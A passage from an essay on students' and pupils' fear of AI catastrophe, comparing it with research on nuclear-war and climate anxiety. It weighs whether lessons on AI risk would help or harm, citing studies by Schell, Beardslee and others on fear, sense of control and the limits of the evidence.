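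Enrolment data show changes of subject more clearly, but not the reasons for them. In autumn 2025, about six in ten university computing departments responding to a survey by the Computing Research Association, an American academic body, reported falling undergraduate enrolment. Computer science enrolment across the University of California also fell, by about 6%. Fear that AI will take programming jobs is a likely explanation, as is a weak job market for graduates. Fear of extinction is a much less likely one. Some of the students who left computer science may have chosen a degree in AI instead.

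No large survey appears to have asked students whether the risk of extinction from AI has changed what they study. Research on young people's fear of nuclear war suggests that any answers should be treated with caution. In a 1984 Gallup survey of 514 American teenagers, 49% said that the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on their plans for the future. In a Canadian survey that Schell reviews, 29% of older students said it had affected their plans to marry and have children, and 14% said it had affected their plans about where to live and work. But Beardslee found little evidence of how such attitudes affected what young people did.

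Students who expect AGI soon might reasonably want to work on AI safety before they graduate, but they should also consider what happens if they are wrong. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive in the four years before she finishes her degree. By her own estimate, the world will probably still be fairly normal at the end of that time, and many employers will still want a degree. A year's leave would let her try the work and still return if AGI does not arrive. Returning would be harder if she withdrew permanently.

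### Whether lessons on AI risk would do harm

Adelson and Finn's objection is fairly strong when applied to AI. Most American teenagers in the 1980s had already heard a lot about nuclear war, but today's teenagers seldom bring up AI takeover. A lesson could therefore make some pupils newly afraid of a danger that may not exist.

The usual reply is that avoiding the subject leaves young people alone with their fears. In the Californian survey, 51% said they never spoke to their parents about nuclear war, and television was among their main sources of information. Beardslee thought that partial, dramatic news reports made young people feel more helpless. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* also argues that keeping children from learning about the climate crisis is neither possible nor right. This argument is strongest for pupils who have already heard about AI catastrophe, perhaps from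 a news story about the Hugging Face break-in. It justifies preparing teachers to answer questions, but it is a weaker argument for raising the subject of extinction with a class of ten-year-olds.

Talking about a danger also doesn't necessarily make people less afraid of it. In Schell's sample of 12-year-olds, those who talked about nuclear war more often were more afraid of it, with a correlation of 0.45. They may have talked about it because they were afraid, or become more afraid by talking about it.

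Giving pupils something to do is the best-supported approach, but the evidence is thin. The Burnaby lessons included actions that pupils could take, and the pupils' sense of control rose. Schell also studied a university course that taught students about nuclear war but not how they could bring about change themselves. Their sense of control did not clearly rise, and the share who felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war at least weekly rose from 8% to 53%. This contrast suggests that offering actions may help, but the two groups differed in age, and only 32 students on the course answered the final questionnaire. Some supporters of nuclear education also worried about its effect on students. In 1985 Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling more powerless and depressed.

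For AI, teachers would have to choose the action carefully, because it would be dishonest to tell a 14-year-old that her letter to a politician will stop superintelligence. Beardslee's more modest idea of action included learning about the subject and talking to others, which any school could offer without asking pupils to campaign.

Researchers have tested the effects of being open about uncertainty mainly on adults. In experiments, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly. They did not test whether ranges reassure frightened teenagers. Telling pupils that experts' estimates vary widely might reassure those who thought catastrophe was certain, but it could unsettle those who had assumed there was no risk.

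There is less evidence for support from teachers or counsellors. David London (1985), whose study Schell summarises, held a one-day workshop on nuclear war for 72 high school students, with group discussions and an exercise on hope. Most of the students did not become substantially more anxious, but the study had no comparison group. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, an interview study about climate distress, some counsellors felt overwhelmed by a subject that was new to them, and one said it wasn't coming up in sessions with young people. Few counsellors are likely to know more about AI risk than about climate distress.

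No trial of lessons on AI catastrophe appears to have included any of these practices. A school trial should measure pupils' anxiety as well as their opinions. It should also count how many pupils become seriously distressed, because average anxiety could stay the same while a few vulnerable pupils got much worse.
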